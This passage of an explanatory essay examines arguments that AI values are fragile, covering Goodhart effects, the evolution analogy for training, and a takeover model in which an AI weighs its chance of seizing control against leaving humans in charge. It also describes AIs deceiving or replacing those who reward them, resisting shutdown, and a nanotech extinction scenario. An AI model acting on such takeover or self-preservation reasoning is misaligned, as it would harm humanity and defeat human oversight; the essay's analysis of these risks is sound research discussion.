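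| Units taken from freedom | Value left if the amounts multiply | Value left if their square roots add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 81% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 94.9% |

If total value is the product of the amounts, an AI that could move only one unit would seem to have almost exactly the right values, but the same AI with full control would destroy all the value. The AI would do little harm, however powerful it became, if total value were instead the sum of the square roots. Fragility therefore depends on how values combine, and the thesis that values are complex doesn't settle this.

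The loss of freedom in the example fits a more general result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, an optimizer whose goals leave out some attributes drives those attributes to their minimum if it eventually settles into a stable state. As long as any of an omitted attribute remains, the optimizer can give some up to get more of something its goals include.

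An AI might instead care about everything humans care about, but in the wrong proportions. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses when maximizing a simplified measure does harm, and has argued that cases of wrong proportions deserve study too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this suggestion, using the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the AI gives the number of meals enough weight, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely. The outcome will at least be efficient, in that neither attribute can rise without lowering the other. How bad the outcome is depends on what is physically possible and on how humans rank the results.

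### What counts as a small error

Suppose researchers test an AI by comparing its values with human values across many possible states of the world, and approve it if the two rarely differ by more than a small amount. Cross and colleagues also prove that, in their model, where states vary continuously, some disastrous set of values will pass this test however strict it is. To construct it, they roughly copy the human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI prefers that state to all others. The test will hardly ever sample the spike, but a powerful optimizer will find it.

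In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with only four possible switch settings. The humans rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the fourth at 1, so it crashes the trains.

These proofs show that some disastrous values would pass the test, but estimating the danger also requires knowing how likely training is to produce such values. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural candidates would be well aligned.

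Some small errors are much safer than others. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* defines value as the smallest of a hundred components, so leaving out one of them, such as autonomy, can reduce the whole to zero. But suppose the definition is complete and the error only adds between 0 and 1 to each outcome's score. The AI will then choose a worse outcome over the best one only if the error is large enough to offset the difference in value between them, so the outcome it chooses can be at most one unit worse than the best. If one unit is small compared with the total, the future is nearly as good as it could have been.

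So an error in values is fairly harmless if it is small everywhere, but it may be fatal if it is large in a few places. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, Cross agrees that a limit on the error in every state would rule out the worst outcomes, but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change in one small region can break it.

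The effect of optimization also depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which choosing the highest score remains useful if extremely good outcomes are more common. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the highest scores increasingly reflect error, and further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful.

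### Grace's faces

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that realistic errors look like Yudkowsky's examples. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, she wrote that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But machine learning systems trained to imitate faces almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned values from examples might get many of them slightly wrong, rather than lack one entirely like the minds Yudkowsky describes.

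One reply to Grace's example is that a face generator produces typical faces. *Embedded Agency* argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which comes from optimizing too hard. A closer comparison to a powerful optimizer would be a search through all possible images for the one that a trained system rates most highly as a face. Grace's example is good evidence that machines can learn a complicated pattern without dropping a major part of it, but weaker evidence about what happens when a powerful optimizer pushes the learned pattern to its limit.

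A reviewer of Grace's post thought that both sides were asking an incomplete question. Fragility depends on the kind of error and on the process that turns goals into outcomes. A wine glass, for example, survives hot water but not a fall. In the example of the ten goods, the same omission loses 0.6 per cent of the value or all of it, depending on how much control the AI has. The size of an error also depends on how one measures it, since two ideas that seem close to a human may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world.

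On this view, Yudkowsky can be right about the loss of consciousness under extreme optimization, and Grace can be right about the ordinary mistakes of a trained system. But in his entry on complexity, Yudkowsky also makes the broader claim that an AI with 950 bytes of a thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. His only example is again the loss of the conscious observer, which gives little evidence of what would happen if a different fifty bytes were missing.

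### Are other people paperclip maximizers?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what follows if slight differences in values are fatal. The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to differences however small, so it also applies to the differences between humans. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. If they still held these views after enough information and thought, they would count as paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

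An agent's values on reflection are the values it would endorse after such a process. People who agree in daily life may disagree widely about an ideal universe. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would treat a sick child, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and end in distant towns. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which state of pleasure is best, and each group would then see the others' universes as wasted.

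Carlsmith takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values would ruin the future, I can trust only myself with it. But my values may shift slightly when I read a book or fall in love, so I can't trust my future self either, and the person I am at this moment would have to take over the universe.

He states plainly that "this isn't Yudkowsky's view", and he himself thinks that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. His point is that several of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead in this direction unless something stops them. Rejecting or weakening any of the following would help to block the conclusion:

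- **People's values remain different on reflection.** Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, so their values might converge. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator might well produce a mostly great future.
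- **Small differences in values lead to very different futures.** They may not, if values combine more like the square roots than the product, or if people's selfish desires need only limited resources. Carlsmith notes that if limited desires make humans safer to each other, they might do the same for AIs.
- **One agent optimizes everything as hard as it can.** People have never needed identical values to live together, partly because laws, incentives and rivals limit what any of them can do. Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that optimize less, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of the available actions. If one action in a thousand is disastrous, a random choice from the best tenth will hit a disaster at most one time in a hundred.

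Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that an AI's values would converge with ours. Failed predictions can correct a false belief, but nothing comparable corrects a goal, so minds that think carefully can settle on many different goals. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't apply to humans as well. Their values start out closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown how close is close enough. A reader had already raised the same worry in a comment on *Value is Fragile*, saying that even a compromise between all human moralities might horrify him. Someone replied that he wouldn't stay horrified for long.

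A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that each new person has somewhat different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. This suggests that agents with different values can benefit each other while power is shared, though it doesn't refute the argument about a single agent with complete control. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among AIs might not be enough, since a universe divided between AIs that make staples and AIs that make thumbtacks could still contain nothing humans value.

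He also thinks that if we would expect to like the futures other people would build, then slight differences in values don't always ruin the future, and the reasons they don't might also apply to some AIs.

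## How do these claims lead to the prediction of AI catastrophe?

Even if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, disaster follows only if somebody builds an AI with the wrong values and the AI gains enough power to act on them. The whole argument has five steps:

1. Reality does not favour the good. Yudkowsky argues for this in *Beyond the Reach of God* and, for living things, in *An Alien God*.
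2. Intelligence does not supply good goals. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* supports this by tracing human values to an evolutionary history that an AI would not share.
3. Training will not reliably give an AI the values its developers intend. None of the four essays argues for this, though *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a possible precedent.
4. A powerful AI with other values will take control of the world. The four essays do not argue for this either.
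5. What the AI then makes will be almost worthless. This is the thesis of *Value is Fragile*.

If the claims about reality and intelligence are true, we can't count on the world to protect us or on a clever AI to turn out good without help. But it doesn't follow that developers will fail to make a good one. Someone could accept everything in the four essays and think that training has a 60 per cent chance of failing and that an AI with the wrong values has a 50 per cent chance of taking control. That person should put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent. Someone else who accepts the same essays but puts both figures at 95 per cent should put it at about 90 per cent. The evidence on training and takeover has to come from outside the essays.

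Yudkowsky set out much of his case on both in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published its own edition, *AGI Ruin*.

### What the argument from priors can support

Carlsmith's argument from priors underlies the claims about reality and intelligence. Good outcomes are specific, so before looking at the evidence, nobody should expect an undirected process to produce one. The same reasoning applies to an AI's goals, because only a few of the things a mind could want to do with the matter in the universe would appeal to Yudkowsky. Malice is as specific as kindness, so the argument is a reason to expect an indifferent AI, though Carlsmith notes that indifference can easily be bad in its own way.

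His objection that the prior depends on one's ethics matters here too. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could be content with a universe of paperclips, if nothing suffered while the AI made them. For that person, most possible goals are harmless, and the claim that the AI's future would be worthless is false. Yudkowsky wants love, novelty and discovery, which most possible goals would not produce.

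A more serious difficulty is that developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. A random string of a thousand bits has practically no chance of matching a given message, but a person who copies the message will usually get it right. Carlsmith similarly points out that people can aim a gun even though it can fire at countless targets. He thinks the argument often relies on the fragility of value at this point, because it makes the acceptable targets very small. But developers could still hit a small target if their aim were good enough, so the argument also needs evidence about how accurately training can set an AI's goals.

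### Would a smarter mind find the good?

Some moral realists hope that nobody will have to aim an AI at good values. They sometimes start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference seems irrational, and one might expect him to drop it if he became fully rational. The realists argue that a mind far cleverer than any human would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

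Carlsmith replies by asking how minds could come to know moral truth. If moral truth has no influence on nature, humans have no more reason to trust their moral intuitions than a paperclip maximizer has to trust its own, and realism implies nothing about how AIs will behave. If minds can learn moral truth through reason, and are also motivated by it, developers could skip training an AI on human judgements of its behaviour, since the AI would become good once it reasoned well enough.

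Few realists are willing to bet on that, and most allow that an AI could know what is good without caring about it. If so, Parfit's man could admit that his preference is arbitrary and still keep it. Carlsmith also expects that if reason did reveal the good to a superior mind, the good would be stranger than a list of things humans already like. He distrusts the common argument that life would be meaningless without moral truths, because a reason to want realism to be true is not evidence that it is.

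### Evolution as a precedent for training

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce a measured error, called the loss. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that training on an exact loss does not produce a system that wants to minimize that loss. His evidence is that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet produced people who use contraception. He calls this the only known case of an optimizing process creating general intelligence.

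He also thinks it is ominous that what people wanted diverged so late from what spread their genes. By his reckoning, farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and even farming did not immediately cause this divergence. Contraception came later, in a rapid burst of technology. An AI might similarly behave well throughout its development and stop when its abilities suddenly increase. Yudkowsky sums this up by saying that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

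Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use the same precedent in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, the precedent is their main argument that methods based on gradient descent are doomed, and it appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For".

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) gives the strongest reply in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up. Pope argues that natural selection never trained human values directly. It shaped genes, the genes built a brain with reward circuits, and the brain learned over a lifetime. At a conservative estimate of two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection takes a single step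 in that time. Selection doesn't correct a brain that starts learning the wrong things, but AI developers adjust the whole system directly. Pope also stresses this difference in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

He adds that ancestral and modern humans learned from different experiences. They resemble two systems trained separately on different data, which naturally behave differently. So contraception isn't a case of one trained system misbehaving in a new environment.

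Pope explains the leap in human ability in a similar way. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. If culture preserves even one part in ten thousand of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than selection does. AI training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, so ending such waste can't produce a similar leap. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or collect their own training data, and he considers the second riskier for their values. He expects alignment methods to keep working through such advances. To check this, he listed eight alignment methods and eleven improvements in capability, and predicted that none of the improvements would interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. He urged researchers to test this prediction.

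*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts some of these distinctions but denies that they make evolution irrelevant. It argues that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, people would reasonably have found that reassuring about AI, so the opposite outcome must be at least slightly worrying. It also argues that separate training runs offer little reassurance. If values depend heavily on the details of each run, developers who keep training more capable systems with new data and methods may keep getting different values.

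Evolution shows that optimizing hard for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. But it is a single case, and Pope has identified specific features of it that AI training lacks, so it doesn't justify near certainty that training will fail.

Other comparisons might be more useful. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder who selects for a purpose. Muir's hens show that breeding can fail or succeed. His first method produced bullies, but he could see the problem and change the method. Yudkowsky worries that a powerful enough AI would not allow a second attempt. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* prefers to compare AI training with the way a person's reward circuits shape their values during life, and considers experiments on language models even more relevant.

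### Knowing human values and having them

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair and wants to rescue their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner sets it to favour outcomes in which the mother is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

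GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to do much better than the Outcome Pump. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that it usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He focused on what MIRI called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought GPT-4 was on the way to doing this about as well as an ordinary person. MIRI had expected it to be hard both to produce such a function and to make an AI care about its answers, so he argued that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it had thought. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values.

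In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The essay's point was that those values are complex, which matters because an AI would have to want what people value. An AI could know exactly what people value and use that knowledge only to manipulate them.

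The distinction is correct, but Barnett had already disowned the claim that Yudkowsky rejects in the note. Readers of Barnett's post raised an objection closer to his argument. A very short program could tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but this would not make the AI safe. Others replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context for its decisions, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI's own reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that as an AI learns more about the world, every goal, including bad ones, becomes easier to specify in terms of what it knows. The important question is whether training finds human values more easily than the alternatives.

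A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour, arguing that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and do not pursue them literally to a disastrous extreme. This is harder to dismiss as mere knowledge, because a system's behaviour is evidence of what training has made it aim at. But a model may behave well because it has come to share its users' aims, or because it has learned to do whatever earns a high score. These usually lead to the same actions, and researchers can tell them apart only when the highest-scoring action differs from what users want.

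In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI aiming for a high score would kill us, because it could also get that score by deceiving or replacing the people who award it. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to the way the list treats reward. He sees reward as a tool for reinforcing good ways of thinking, and does not expect a trained system to try to maximize it. If Turner is right, good behaviour is somewhat better evidence that a model shares its users' aims.

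### Why would an AI take control?

An AI with the wrong values would still need a reason to seize power, and an opportunity. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals have similar uses for resources, and nearly all of them will achieve less if someone switches them off. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI list that a paperclip maximizer could make paperclips out of people's atoms without hating them. To illustrate the opportunity, he describes an AI that orders proteins online and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once.

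Carlsmith considers the risk disturbingly large, but calls the expectation that AIs will converge on harmful power-seeking "one of the weaker bits of the AI risk story". An AI might get most of what it wants from modest resources, or care only about the near future. Accepting power when it has no downsides, even ethical ones, is also very different from trying to become a dictator.

In August 2024, Carlsmith examined what the fragility of value adds to this part of the argument. His answer depends on how easily the AI could win. Let p be the AI's chance of success, T the value it places on a world it controls, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of the best future in which it leaves humans in charge. If it has no objection to the means, it gains by trying when

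p × T + (1 − p) × F > B.

Suppose T is 100 and F is 0. An AI that values a human-run future at 99 would get nearly everything it wants without a takeover. But if a takeover attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 99.9, so the AI still gains by trying. When takeover is this easy, the argument therefore doesn't depend on fragility. Carlsmith notes that it could apply even to an AI with excellent values, unless those values include an objection to taking over.

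If the chance of success is only 50 per cent, an attempt is worth 50, and the same AI does better by leaving humans in charge. An AI that values the human-run future at 10 would still try. Fragility matters here because a paperclip maximizer would see little value in a flourishing human civilization, just as people would see little in a universe of paperclips. If even slightly different values have this effect, B will be low for almost any AI that isn't perfectly aligned.

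People could raise B by credibly promising to share power and resources, which might satisfy an AI with limited wants. They could also give AIs short-term goals that a takeover would not serve. If an AI needed help from many others with different values, it would have to share the gains, which would lower T.

Fragility bears most directly on what happens after a takeover, since it explains why an AI with roughly human values might still make a nearly worthless world. One plan for avoiding this is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and let it run everything. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky rejects this plan because he thinks human values are too complex for anyone to get it right on the first try. The main alternative is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even though its values are imperfect. He thinks this is slightly less hopeless,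 but that it conflicts with the reasons almost any capable agent has to keep itself running.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about working with imperfect values. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* reviews a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is part of a series about controlling AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their labour safely.

Showing that the future would be worthless is also not enough to show that everyone will die. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI list that he is not asking for an AI with exact human values. He would accept one that could do some enormously useful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people, and he adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". *Value is Fragile* does not rule out that an AI with badly distorted values might waste nearly all of the universe and still care enough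 about people to leave them the Earth.
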